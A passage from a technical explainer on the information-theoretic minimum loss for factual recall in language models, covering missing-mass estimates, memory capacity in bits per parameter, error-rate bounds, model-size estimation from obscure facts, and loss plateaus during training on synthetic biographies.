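Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, measured the effect by training the same network on artificial biographies with 16-bit and with 4-bit arithmetic. The final losses differed by about half a per cent, but the 4-bit version needed about a third more repetitions of a fact to recall it equally well. The difference in loss was small partly because frequent facts dominate the average. Lu and Zhang divided the people into nine equal groups, which appeared 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 times in training, and their test text mentioned people in the same proportions. The most frequent group accounts for half of the tokens that state facts, and the rarest for one in 511. If a model knew none of the birthdays in the rarest group instead of all of them, its average loss on birthdays would be higher by 5.90/511 = 0.012 nats.

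Allen-Zhu and Li therefore sum the loss over only the tokens that state the fact, instead of averaging it. In "received mentorship and guidance from faculty members at Massachusetts Institute of Technology", those are the tokens in the university's name.

Mixing loss per token with loss per fact gives badly wrong results. A model that has no information about a two-token birthday has an average loss of 2.95 nats per token. Comparing this with the 5.90 nats for the whole fact would wrongly suggest that the model had half the information needed to predict the birthday.

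### Different wordings of the same answer

Several strings of text can express one answer. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, imagine a model that answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" (probability 0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) or "London" (0.1). The entropy of the three strings is 0.94 nats. Adding up the probabilities of the two correct strings leaves 0.9 for Paris and 0.1 for London, with an entropy of 0.33 nats. The other 0.6 nats or so are uncertainty about phrasing. This is the chain rule again:

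H(string) = H(answer) + H(string | answer)

If texts write birthdays in four equally common formats, the minimum loss for the string rises from 5.90 to 7.29 nats. A model that has learned the birthday still loses ln 4 = 1.39 nats, because it can't predict the format. The formula also requires each string to have only one meaning, but "03-05" means 3 May in Britain and 5 March in the United States. Kalai and colleagues avoided both problems by specifying the format in their prompt, and their theory assumes only one way to write each fact.

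When the answer can be phrased in any way, the loss on the fact is minus the logarithm of the total probability of all correct phrasings. For the model above, that is 0.11 nats, compared with 0.69 if only the exact string "Paris" counts. Nobody can list every paraphrase of a long answer, so Kuhn and colleagues sample several answers and use a smaller model to group two together if each implies the other in the context of the question. On 300 hand-labelled examples, the grouping was right about 93 per cent of the time for one set of questions and 96 per cent for another.

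Their method estimates the entropy of the model's own answers, which they call semantic entropy. This differs from the model's loss. A model that is certain of the wrong date has almost zero semantic entropy but a very high loss.

### Abstentions in the training text

Some texts that raise a question don't answer it. In the model of arbitrary facts used by Kalai and colleagues, a text states the correct answer with probability α and otherwise contains "I don't know". A predictor that doesn't know the answer faces two uncertainties, whether the text will give an answer and, if so, which one. By the chain rule, the minimum is

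h(α) + α log K

where h(α) = −α log α − (1 − α) log(1 − α) is called the binary entropy. For α = 0.5 and K = 365, this is 0.69 + 2.95 = 3.64 nats. The best prediction gives "I don't know" a probability of one half and each date 0.5/365. A predictor that knows the birthday still can't tell whether the text will state it, so its minimum is h(α).

| Share of texts that state the birthday (α) | Minimum without knowing it, in nats | Minimum when knowing it | Difference |
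|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.90 | 0 | 5.90 |
| 0.9 | 5.63 | 0.33 | 5.31 |
| 0.5 | 3.64 | 0.69 | 2.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.59 |

A loss well below 5.90 nats is therefore not evidence of knowledge if the data contain many abstentions. The minimum also depends on the choice of test texts. With α = 0.5, the best prediction has a loss of 0.69 nats on each abstention and 6.59 on each text that states a date. A researcher who tests only texts with dates can divide the model's probability for the correct date by its total probability for all dates, which brings the minimum back to 5.90.

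Wrong answers in the data raise the minimum only for a predictor that knows the fact. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) analyses texts that state the true answer with probability ρ and otherwise a random one. If the predictor doesn't know the true birthday, the minimum is still 5.90 nats, because every date remains equally likely. With ρ = 0.9, a predictor that does know it has a minimum of 0.91 nats. If it can also tell which texts are unreliable, its minimum falls to 0.1 × 5.90 = 0.59 nats.

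### One synthetic biography in full

One of Allen-Zhu and Li's invented people is Anya Briar Forger, born on 2 October 1996 in Princeton. She studied communications at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and works for Meta in Menlo Park. They chose each attribute independently, with all its values equally likely, except that the employer determines the city where the person works. Someone who knows only Anya's name and how the biographies were made has these minimums:

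| Attribute | Possible values | Minimum, in nats | Minimum, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth month | 12 | 2.48 | 3.58 |
| Birth day | 28 | 3.33 | 4.81 |
| Birth year | 200 | 5.30 | 7.64 |
| Birth city | 200 | 5.30 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 5.70 | 8.23 |
| Degree subject | 100 | 4.61 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 5.57 | 8.04 |
| City of work | 1, given the employer | 0 | 0 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
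| Total | about 212 trillion combinations | 33.0 | 47.6 |

Treating the city of work as another independent choice would count impossible combinations, such as a Meta employee working in a city where Meta has no headquarters. The sentences come in random order, so the city sometimes appears before the employer. Part of the employer's 5.57 nats is then counted for the city instead, and the total is unchanged. If a prompt already includes Anya's employer, Meta, and the pronoun "she", we subtract 5.57 and 0.69 nats, which leaves 26.7.

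The minimum also depends on the wording. Each attribute has 50 sentence templates, and the six sentences can come in 720 orders. If all templates and orders are equally likely, the wording adds 6 ln 50 + ln 720 = 30.1 nats, almost as much as the facts. A model that had memorised every fact about Anya would still have a loss of 30.1 nats on a new biography of her. A model that knew only the templates and the lists of values would have a minimum of 63.0 nats, not counting her name.

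These totals depend on how the researchers made the data. Zucchet and colleagues also used six attributes, with 800 cities, 200 universities, 100 degree subjects and 500 companies, but they chose the place of residence independently of the employer. The minimum is about 40.7 nats per biography, or 6.8 per attribute. Most of the difference from Allen-Zhu and Li's 33.0 comes from the place of residence, which adds ln 800 = 6.68 nats instead of zero.

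## Adding up the minimum for a whole collection of facts

So far we have calculated the minimum loss for one fact at a time. Across a whole collection, a model may lack some facts because they never appeared in its training data, or because it doesn't have the capacity to store all the facts that did. We can calculate the loss from each cause and then combine the two. To keep the calculations simple, we assume that every fact in this section is arbitrary and has K equally likely answers.

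### Facts absent from the training data

Suppose a training text consists of ten notices, each giving one person's birthday. Three are about Ana, two about Ben, two about Carla, and one each about Dev, Elif and Femi. The missing mass is the probability that the next question concerns someone who isn't in the notices. The sample doesn't show how often other people come up, but we can estimate the missing mass by setting aside each notice in turn, treating it as the next question, and checking whether its subject appears in the other nine. The subject is absent only when we set aside the notice about Dev, Elif or Femi, which is three times out of ten, so the estimate is 0.3.

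This is the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953: the number of singletons divided by the number of training samples. To see why it works, let p(s) be the probability that a notice or a question concerns person s. If the n notices are independent, then

expected share of singletons = Σ p(s) (1 − p(s))^(n−1)

expected missing mass = Σ p(s) (1 − p(s))^n

The sums differ only by a factor of 1 − p(s) in each term. This factor is very close to 1 for rare subjects, which make up nearly all of the missing mass when the sample is large.

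Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, cite a proof that the estimate is very likely to be within about 1/√n of the true missing mass, whatever the distribution, if we ignore logarithmic factors. For ten notices that is 0.32 either way, which is too wide to be useful. For a million it is 0.001. (Their own use for the estimate is to bound how often a model states something false, which we come to later.)

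The missing mass is the share of questions that are about missing people, which can be very different from the share of people who are missing. Suppose half of all notices are about ten celebrities and the other half are about a million other people, all equally likely. After 100,000 notices, about 95 per cent of the people haven't appeared, but the missing mass is only 0.48, because half the questions are about celebrities.

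A predictor with a perfect memory has no loss on the people it has seen and a loss of at least log K on the others. Therefore

minimum loss = missing mass × log K

The minimum is 0.3 × 5.90 = 1.77 nats per question for the ten notices and 2.81 nats for the 100,000 notices. If some types of fact have a higher entropy than others, we multiply each type's missing mass by its entropy and add the results.

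The formula assumes that questions come up in the same proportions as training texts. If a researcher instead picked people evenly from the full list, 95 per cent of them would be missing, and the minimum would be 5.61 nats rather than 2.81. Developers usually remove duplicates from the training text, which causes a similar mismatch. If three copies of a web page state a fact and the developers keep one, the fact becomes a singleton, although people may ask about it as often as before.

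Kalai and Vempala suggest that unremarkable facts, such as those in the minutes of public meetings, often appear only once, even in a text as large as the web. They imagine that half of all posts about who ate what for lunch might be singletons. They note that when frequencies follow a power law, a constant fraction of the subjects often appear exactly once, however large the collection grows. Because this is a fraction of the subjects rather than of the texts, the missing mass can still shrink as the collection grows.

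### Facts that don't fit in memory

Now suppose the training text states every fact, but the model can hold only B bits about them. Nichani and colleagues prove a minimum for this case. They number the questions from the most to the least frequent and write p(x) for the probability of question x. A learner sees the whole table of answers, writes down a model of B bits, and then predicts every answer from that model alone. The proof has four steps:

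1. A model of B bits contains at most B bits of information about the table, and so do any predictions computed from it.
2. The answers are independent, so the amounts of information about the individual answers add up to at most B.
3. By the earlier formula for partial knowledge, the expected loss on question x is at least log K − I(x). Here I(x) is the information that the predictions contain about its answer, which is never more than log K.
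4. The average loss is therefore at least Σ p(x) [log K − I(x)]. Each bit spent on question x lowers this sum by p(x), so the best policy is to store the most frequent facts in full until the memory runs out.

The memory has room for B/log K facts, with the logarithm in bits, which gives

expected loss ≥ log K × (total probability of all facts beyond the B/log K most frequent)

If B/log K is not a whole number, we round it up. The theorem as printed includes one fact too many in the sum, so it gives some loss even when the memory is large enough for every fact. The proof supports the version given here.

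For example, suppose people ask about Ana half the time, Ben a quarter of the time, Carla 15 per cent and Dev 10 per cent, and each question has eight possible answers, or 3 bits. A memory of 6 bits holds the answers for Ana and Ben. Carla and Dev account for the other quarter of the questions, so the minimum loss is 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 bits per question. A seventh bit, used for Carla's answer, would lower it by 0.15 bits.

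The B bits cover only the answers. Nichani and colleagues treat the list of numbers that represents each name as fixed in advance, so recognising a name uses none of the memory. A real model also has to learn the names, which leaves less memory for the answers.

The popularity of facts is often described by a power law, in which p(x) is proportional to x^−α for some α above 1. If the memory holds the m most frequent facts and the list is very long, the remaining facts have a total probability roughly proportional to m^(1−α). Since m is proportional to B, the minimum loss falls no faster than B^(1−α), up to a constant factor. Halving the minimum takes twice the memory when α = 2, four times when α = 1.5, and about a thousand times when α = 1.1. Nichani and colleagues show that a simple network storing the most frequent facts comes within logarithmic factors of this limit.

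If all facts are equally frequent, there is no reason to store one rather than another based on popularity. One million birthdays contain 8.51 million bits of information. A model with 4 million bits of memory cannot store the other 4.51 million, so its minimum loss is 4.51 bits, or 3.13 nats, per birthday.

### Combining the two shortages

A model usually has both problems. Its minimum loss is then log K times the probability that a question is about a fact that either never appeared in the training text (the missing mass) or appeared there but was not among the B/log K most frequent facts.

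The table applies this to the million equally frequent birthdays and the 4-million-bit memory, for training texts that cover different numbers of people. Losses are in bits per question.

| People in the training text | Loss from absent facts | Loss from lack of memory | Total minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 6.81 | 0 | 6.81 |
| 400,000 | 5.11 | 0 | 5.11 |
| 700,000 | 2.55 | 1.96 | 4.51 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 4.51 | 4.51 |

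The memory is full at about 470,000 people. Beyond that point, more training text moves loss from one column to the other without changing the total. Collecting more birthdays would not lower the minimum below 4.51 bits, even if 300,000 people were still missing from the data. A larger memory would not help a model trained on only 200,000 people, because their birthdays already fit.

When some facts are more popular than others, the two shortages overlap more, because the absent facts are mostly rare ones that a small memory would leave out anyway.

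### One bit stored, one bit saved

The model can reach the minimum loss on the million birthdays in more than one way. It can store about 470,000 dates in full and nothing about the rest, or it can store 4 bits about every birthday, which narrows each one from 365 dates to about 23. The average loss is about 4.51 bits either way.

Rate-distortion theory, which Shannon developed in 1959, explains why. It asks how many bits per item we need to store in order to reproduce some data with a given average error, which it calls the distortion. If the distortion is log loss, the answer is a straight line. Let U be whatever the memory holds about an answer A. Storing U takes at least I(A; U) bits per fact, and the loss is at least H(A | U). These two quantities add up to the entropy of the answer, so

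bits stored per fact + loss in bits ≥ H(A)

Courtade and Weissman proved a more general result in *Multiterminal Source Coding under Logarithmic Loss* (2011), where separate encoders compress two related sets of data. *Outer Bounds for Multiterminal Source Coding via a Strong Data Processing Inequality* (2013) restates the result as a requirement that the storage be at least a mutual information and each loss at least a conditional entropy. With one set of data, this reduces to the line above.

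The exchange is one for one because partial knowledge lowers log loss. By contrast, on a test that only counts wrong answers, a predictor that has narrowed a birthday to 23 dates must still pick one, and it is wrong 22 times out of 23.

### Counting errors instead

*The Cost of Compression* gives the corresponding minimum for error counts. Wang, Xu and Guo consider N equally frequent questions, of which M appear in the training data. The model has B bits of memory and must answer every question. They prove that

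error rate ≥ (M/N) × δ(B/M) + (1 − M/N) × (1 − 1/K)

The second term is the cost of guessing on questions that were absent from the training data. In the first term, δ(r) is the lowest possible error rate on the facts in the training data when the memory has r bits for each. To find it, we solve this equation for D:

r = log₂ K − h(D) − D log₂(K − 1)

Here h is the binary entropy in bits. In the equation, the r stored bits and the remaining uncertainty add up to log₂ K bits. Part of the remaining uncertainty is whether the recalled answer is wrong, which contributes h(D) bits. The rest is which of the other K − 1 answers is right when the recalled one is wrong.

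With ten possible answers, a fact contains 3.32 bits. If the memory has 2 bits per fact, the lowest possible error rate is about 19 per cent. Storing as many facts as possible in full gives an error rate of about 36 per cent, because the memory has room for only 60 per cent of them and guesses on the other 40 per cent are wrong nine times in ten.

A model with limited memory can make fewer errors by storing a summary of several facts than by storing some of them in full. For example, a model might have one bit of memory for three yes-or-no facts. If the bit stores the first answer, the model guesses the other two and makes one error on average, a rate of 33 per cent. If the bit instead stores the majority answer, and the model gives it to all three questions, it makes no errors when the three answers agree and one when they don't. They agree a quarter of the time, so the error rate is 25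 per cent. Codes that cover more facts at once reduce the error rate further, to a limit of about 17 per cent with one bit for every three facts.

The next table compares three ways to use the same memory. Within each column, all three have almost the same average log loss, about 1.3 bits for ten answers and 4.5 bits for birthdays, but their error rates are very different.

| What the memory holds | Error rate with 10 answers and 2 bits per fact | Error rate with 365 dates and 4 bits per fact |
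|---|---|---|
| A short list of possible answers for every fact | 60 per cent | 96 per cent |
| Some facts in full and nothing about the others | 36 per cent | 53 per cent |
| The best code for avoiding errors | 19 per cent | 42 per cent |

The best code for avoiding errors also reaches the minimum log loss. With ten possible answers, the model can give the recalled answer a probability of 0.81 and each of the others about 0.02, which gives a loss of 3.32 − 2 = 1.32 bits. But a model can reach the minimum log loss and still make far more errors than necessary, so we can't work out an error rate from the loss alone.

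Wang, Xu and Guo calculated the lowest possible error rates for a model with a small memory when it is trained on more and more facts. They took 5,000 questions with ten possible answers each and a memory of 160 bits, enough to store 48 facts in full. When the training data contains 50 of the facts, the lowest error rate is 1 per cent on those facts and 89.1 per cent on all 5,000 questions. With 2,000 facts, the error rate on facts in the training data rises to 78.7 per cent, but the overall rate falls to 85.5 per cent. The researchers stress that limited memory alone does not mean more data must make an ideal learner worse.

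These figures assume that the model needs no memory to separate the questions its training data covered from the rest. Storing a list of which 2,000 of the 5,000 questions were covered would take about 4,850 bits, 30 times the memory the model has for answers.

### Testing the bound with invented facts

Wang, Xu and Guo also taught random facts to real models. They paired invented names with random digits from 0 to 9, so guessing is wrong 90 per cent of the time. They then trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, on these pairs using LoRA. This method leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, called an adapter. A setting called the rank determines the adapter's size. The table gives the error rates, in per cent, on facts the model had seen.

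| Adapter rank | 512 facts | 2,048 facts | 8,192 facts | 28,672 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 70.4 | 88.4 |
| 16 | 3.2 | 4.7 | 38.2 | 86.2 |
| 64 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 10.5 | 71.2 |

Errors increase with the number of facts and decrease with the size of the adapter, as the theory predicts. Three other models, with 30 to 32 billion parameters, followed the same pattern at rank 16. On 8,192 facts, their error rates were 29 to 43 per cent.

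Tests on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B separated forgotten facts from absent ones. The model's error rate stayed between 89 and 90 per cent for names that were never in the training data. For names it had seen, the error rate depended on how the question was worded. With 512 facts, it was 3.5 per cent on direct questions and 15.2 per cent on paraphrases, and with 8,192 facts, it rose to 33.4 and 57.1 per cent. A fact can therefore be in memory but hard to retrieve when the question is reworded.

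The experiments agree with the bound in direction but not in size. We can use the equation for δ in reverse to find the least an adapter must have stored. At rank 64, an error rate of 10.5 per cent on 8,192 facts requires at least 2.5 bits per fact, or about 20,500 bits in total. If the same adapter had used 20,500 bits for 28,672 facts, its error rate could have been as low as 51 per cent, but it was 71 per cent. A fixed memory limit therefore doesn't explain the whole increase, and some of it probably comes from facts interfering with one another during training. The researchers warn against reading the results as evidence that language models use the ideal code.

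They also tested related facts, where one random digit determined the answers to ten different questions. This lowered the error rate from 44.7 to 9.1 per cent with 8,192 questions, and from 86.6 to 56.3 per cent with 28,672. But those 28,672 questions depended on only 2,868 independent facts, and the model still had a higher error rate on them than on 8,192 unrelated facts. So deriving answers from a stored fact seems to cause errors that the theory doesn't account for.

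### How many bits a parameter holds

To apply these formulas to a real model, we need a value for B. The size of the model's file in bits is a safe upper limit, because a file can't hold more information than its length. This limit is very loose, though, since a model with 7 billion 16-bit parameters takes up 112 billion bits, and much of that has nothing to do with facts.

In 2024, Allen-Zhu and Li measured a more realistic figure by training small models, with 1 million to 500 million parameters, on their invented biographies. They calculated the number of stored bits by subtracting the measured loss from the minimum loss for a model that knows nothing about the people. Each person's attributes contribute up to 47.6 bits. The names count too, because a model that has learned which names occur no longer spreads its probability over all the possible ones. With a million people and 160 million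 possible names, this adds log₂ 160 ≈ 7.3 bits per person, so a perfect model would store about 55 million bits in total.

When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored between 2 and 2.3 bits per parameter. Models learned nearly all the facts when storing them required no more than 1.8 bits per parameter. By that measure, the million biographies would need about 30 million parameters. The details of the network's design made little difference. Rounding the trained parameters to 8 bits didn't noticeably reduce the capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

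The figure of 2 bits per parameter depends heavily on the training. With 100 appearances per fact instead of 1,000, the peak was about 1 bit per parameter. When seven of every eight tokens came from irrelevant text, the capacity for useful facts that appeared 100 times fell by a further factor of 20. Putting a special marker in front of the useful text reduced that drop to a factor of 2. The 2-bit figure therefore applies to small models trained on clean, repetitive data, and a model trained on the web may store much less about any particular kind of fact.

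By this measure, the adapters in the Qwen3-8B experiments were far from full. Even at rank 4, the adapter has about 3 million parameters, while 28,672 random digits contain only 95,000 bits. Each fact appeared just 20 times in training, in two wordings on each of ten passes. More training might have lowered the errors without a larger adapter.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) reports that Morris and colleagues (2025) arrived at a higher figure of about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models. This doesn't correct Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate of 2 bits per parameter, which came from counting facts about people. Morris and colleagues tried to measure everything a model has memorised about its particular training data, separately from the general patterns it has learned.

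Other researchers estimate how large a model must be to hold a given set of facts. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) describes an experiment by Lu and colleagues (2024), who found that capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. They estimated that a model would need about 1 trillion parameters to memorise Wikidata, a public database of facts. They based this on 50 to 200 passes through the data. Recall was still improving at up to 1,000 passes, so a smaller model might be enough with longer training.

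*How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* measures the smallest network width that allows perfect recall and finds that it grows only with the logarithm of the number of facts. This can't continue forever in a network with a fixed vocabulary, because the number of parameters grows roughly with the square of the width, while the number of bits needed for perfect recall grows in proportion to the number of facts.

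Language models don't know most people's birthdays because the dates are not in their training data or appear there too rarely. Memory is probably not the main problem. Not counting the names, the birthdays of eight billion people contain about 68 billion bits, which would fit into 34 billion parameters at 2 bits per parameter, or 19 billion at 3.6 bits. Open models with many times as many parameters already exist.

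### Estimating a model's size from obscure facts

Li uses the link between memory and size in reverse, estimating how many parameters a model has from how many obscure facts it knows. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of their leading models, but anyone can ask those models questions. Li's test has 1,400 questions at seven levels of difficulty, on topics such as the founding years of institutions and the research fields of little-known computer scientists. Li excluded questions that a model could answer by reasoning.

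Li gave the test to 93 open models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. The average score rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size. Li used this trend to estimate the sizes of closed models from their scores. As a check, Li predicted the size of each open model from the other 92, and 72 per cent of the predictions were within a factor of two of the actual size.

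The first version of the paper estimated that GPT-5.5 had about 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran the analysis and found two serious problems. The first was in the scoring, which penalised wrong answers. Contrary to the paper's description, the code raised any negative score for a difficulty level to zero. This raised small models' scores most, because they guess more often, and made the estimates for large models too high. The second problem was that 131 of the 1,400 questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. With both problems corrected as far as possible, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion. Sturb and LawrenceC took the drop as evidence that the method is unreliable and didn't present the new figure as the true size.

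Li agreed, saying that the method could not yet give reliable sizes for closed models and that an AI agent had produced the paper, code and data in about four days. The revised version removes 89 questions, no longer penalises wrong answers and gives sizes as ranges. For GPT-5.5, the range is 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters, with a central estimate of 4.7 trillion. Even this range may be too narrow, because only two of the models used to fit the line have more than a trillion parameters.

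This test also measures memory only indirectly, because a refusal counts the same as a wrong answer. The estimated size of Anthropic's Claude Opus falls from about 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 538 billion for 4.7 and 236 billion for 4.8. Li attributes this to more frequent refusals rather than smaller models. The loss on the correct answers would show what a model has memorized even when it refuses to answer, but companies rarely give outsiders the probabilities needed to calculate it.

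Li also found no clear evidence that developers are storing more facts in each parameter, and this result held up in every check that Sturb and LawrenceC ran. If developers were doing so, newer models should score higher than older ones of the same size. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, the revised paper reports an increase of only 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Reasoning scores rose much faster over the same period, with models of a given size gaining about 2 points a month on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions.

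## Reading a training curve against the minimum

A training curve plots a model's loss against the number of training steps. In each step, the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters once, using a batch of texts. To see how a model learns facts, we plot its loss per fact and add horizontal lines at losses we calculated in advance.

### Three reference lines

Suppose a model has to answer four types of question. Each type has eight equally common answers, and no two types share an answer, so there are 32 answers. The highest line is at ln 32 = 3.47 nats, the loss of a predictor that has learned the 32 answers but not which ones go with which type of question. The middle line is at ln 8 = 2.08 nats, the loss of the base-rate prediction. The lowest line is at zero, the loss of a predictor that knows every fact.

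| Loss | What the model must have learned |
|---|---|
| 3.47 nats | Nothing beyond the list of 32 answers |
| Between 3.47 and 2.08 | Something about which answers go with which questions |
| 2.08 nats | The same, but not necessarily anything about individual subjects |
| Between 2.08 and 0 | Something about individual subjects |
| 0 | Every fact |

A loss below the base-rate line proves that a model has learned something, but a model can know many of the facts and still have a loss above the line. For example, a model might know half of all birthdays for certain and, for each of the others, give a probability of 0.999 to a random guess. Its average loss would be 6.4 nats, which is above the base-rate line of 5.90.

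The distance below the middle line shows how much the model must have stored. By the earlier formula for partial knowledge, a loss of 1.50 nats means the model's predictions contain at least 0.58 nats of information about each answer on average. The model might have stored 28 per cent of the facts in full, or a little about all of them.

A real language model's loss curve starts above the top line. Before training, the model spreads its probability roughly evenly over its whole vocabulary, which for 32,000 tokens gives a loss of about 10.4 nats on each answer token.

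### Types of answer first, individual facts later

Nichani and colleagues trained a small network on this example, with 16 subjects. Each prompt contained one subject and one relation at random positions among filler tokens, and the network had to predict the answer. The loss started at the top line, fell to 2.08 nats, stayed there for a while, and then fell to zero.

The relation-only loss counts any answer of the right type as correct. A model that gives all 32 answers equal probability puts a quarter of that probability on the right type, so its relation-only loss is ln 4 = 1.39 nats. The other 2.08 nats of its full loss come from not knowing which of the eight answers of that type is correct. By the time the curve went flat, the relation-only loss had fallen to zero, while all 2.08 nats of the remaining loss were still there.

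The researchers call this pause a hallucination stage. If asked for the capital of France, a model at this stage would name a random country's capital. That answer is plausible but usually wrong, even though the model is calibrated.

The network has a single layer of attention, the part of a transformer that controls how much each earlier token influences a prediction. In this simplified version, an answer's score is a sum over the tokens in the prompt. Each token contributes the product of two learned numbers, one for how much attention it receives and one for how strongly it supports that answer. These numbers start close to zero, so their products grow slowly at first. The products for relations grow faster because each relation appears in a quarter of the prompts and each subject in only a sixteenth.

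Two theorems describe the process for training in infinitely small steps. Theorem 5 is the result we met earlier, that the loss eventually gets as close to zero as we like. Theorem 6 says that the network learns relations before subjects. If there are R relations, at most D answers per relation, and at least 8R√(2D) subjects, as well as enough filler tokens, then with suitably small starting values:

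- the numbers attached to subjects and filler tokens stay close to zero throughout the first stage;
- at some point in that stage, the prediction for every prompt is as close as we like to the base-rate prediction for its relation.

The run with 16 subjects doesn't meet these conditions, since 8 × 4 × √16 is 128. The pause therefore occurs in at least one case that the theorem doesn't cover. However, the researchers warn that the first stage can look different when subjects don't greatly outnumber relations. The theorem doesn't establish how long the network stays near the base-rate prediction.

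In a table this small, the middle line is at 2.08 nats only if each answer is correct for exactly two of the 16 subjects. If we assigned the answers at random, some would be more common than others, and the entropy of the base rates would average about 1.83 nats, so it is safer to calculate the line from the actual table.

### The plateau in a language model

Zucchet and colleagues found the same pattern in a more realistic model, a transformer with 44 million parameters trained on their invented biographies. The standard run had 64,000 people and 16,000 steps of 128 biographies each, so each person appeared about 32 times. They assembled every biography anew from sentence templates in random order. Each sentence gave the person's name and the type of attribute before the value, so a model with perfect knowledge could reach a loss of zero.

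Of the 25 templates for each attribute, the researchers used 20 per person in training and kept five for testing, so a model could not do well only by repeating sentences it had memorised. Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026) show how much this matters in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*. They trained Pythia-160M, a small open model, on one biography of each of 100,000 invented people. The model predicted the first token of an attribute correctly 96 per cent of the time in the training texts, but only 15 per cent of the time in new wordings. With five biographies per person, both figures were about 95 per cent.

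The middle line for Zucchet and colleagues' data, their "no knowledge baseline", is at about 6.8 nats per attribute. They describe three phases:

1. The loss quickly falls to the baseline as the model learns how common each value is.
2. The loss stays at the baseline and the model gets almost no attributes right.
3. The loss falls below the baseline as the model learns facts about individuals.

The same phases appeared when the researchers changed the learning rate, batch size or model size, or replaced attention with a different mechanism. The plateau in the second phase lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people, which they varied from 4,000 to 256,000.

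Their baseline is slightly too high for full dates of birth. There are about 75,000 possible dates and only 64,000 people, so many dates belong to nobody. A predictor that had memorised which dates occur, but not whose they are, could reach a loss about 0.1 nats below the baseline, averaged over the six attributes. A much larger drop, like the one in the third phase, still requires knowledge of individuals.

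### Why the curve goes flat

Zucchet and colleagues offer two explanations, the first of which is statistical. A single biography can't show that a birthplace belongs permanently to a name, so the model has to see several biographies of the same person. With 64,000 people and 128 biographies per step, each person comes up about once every 500 steps. Doubling the number of people doubles that interval, which fits the finding that the plateau grows nearly in proportion to the number of people.

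The second explanation is that the model has to build a circuit, a set of connections that work together, for recalling facts. Earlier research on trained models suggests that an early attention layer combines the parts of a name, the layers after it look up what the model has stored under that name, and a late attention layer passes on the attribute needed to complete the sentence. Until that last connection exists, an error in predicting a birthplace mostly changes how the model responds to irrelevant words and hardly changes what it stores about the person.

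To test this, the researchers trained a model and saved copies of it along the way. They then trained a new model from the same initial parameters, but at every step replaced its attention patterns with those of a saved copy processing the same text. The rest of the network learned as usual. With patterns from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained model, probably because attention at that stage goes to the words that indicate the type of attribute. During the plateau, attention gradually moves to the name.

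So once the right attention patterns are in place, a model can store facts without seeing several biographies of each person. It may still need repeated biographies to form those patterns, in which case both explanations would be partly right.

A simpler task shows that slowly learned attention can cause a plateau on its own. *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on sequences of T random vectors with d numbers each, where the correct output depended only on the last vector. At first the model attends to all T vectors equally, so it learns very little about how to turn the last one into the output. Until it has learned some of that, training doesn't shift its attention toward the last vector. The plateau's length was roughly proportional to T√d. There are no people to recognise in this task, so the statistical explanation doesn't apply.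 Repeating one particular vector more often shortened the plateau, even on test data without the repetition. The circuit explanation therefore also predicts a shorter plateau when the same people come up more often, so we can't use the effect of population size to choose between the two explanations.

*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) reports something similar for transformers learning mathematical tasks, such as adding multi-digit numbers. While the loss is flat, the model often gets the easier parts of the output right, and its attention improves gradually before the loss suddenly drops.

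Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to word frequency, much as we did for the network with 16 subjects. In their data with five biographies per person, each template appears in about 5,000 sentences per pass, but each full name appears in only 25. The model therefore learns what to expect from the template long before it learns what to expect from the name. They found that a copy of the model from the plateau gave more similar answers to the same template for different people than a copy from the end of training did.

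### Uneven data

If some people appear much more often than others, the model can build its recall circuit on the frequent ones. Zucchet and colleagues tested this by making the frequency of the i-th person proportional to i^−α. With α = 0 everyone is equally frequent, and a higher α makes the data more uneven. The plateau was shortest for α between 0.6 and 0.8, whatever the number of people. Above that range the plateau grew longer, probably because the model overfitted to the most frequent people.

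Uneven data also makes the model learn the rare people more slowly after the plateau. The researchers got better results by starting with a small group and then switching to the whole population with equal frequencies. With 128,000 people, a model trained this way recalled 95 per cent of the attributes. A model trained on only 83,000 people from start to finish recalled 98 per cent of their attributes, which is only 63 per cent of the attributes of all 128,000.

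### Temporary plateaus and true limits

A flat curve at the base-rate line can mean that the model needs more training, or that it will never learn the facts. If the recall circuit is still forming, longer training is enough. A larger model made little difference in Zucchet and colleagues' experiments, probably because the model already had enough capacity. Their 64,000 biographies contain about 3.8 million bits of facts, far less than 44 million parameters could hold even at 1 bit per parameter.

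Memory matters more when facts compete with other text. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, 2025) mixed biographies of 320,000 invented people into ordinary web text and trained a model with 70 million parameters on it. They varied the biographies' share of the text but held constant the number of times each biography appeared.

| Biographies' share of the training text | Attributes recalled |
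|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 0.5 per cent |
| 40 per cent | 39.7 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 87.1 per cent |

Guessing would get 0.4 per cent right, so at a share of 20 per cent the model had learned essentially nothing about individuals. The researchers then extended that run to 512 billion tokens. By then each biography had appeared about 3,000 times, but accuracy was still close to zero.

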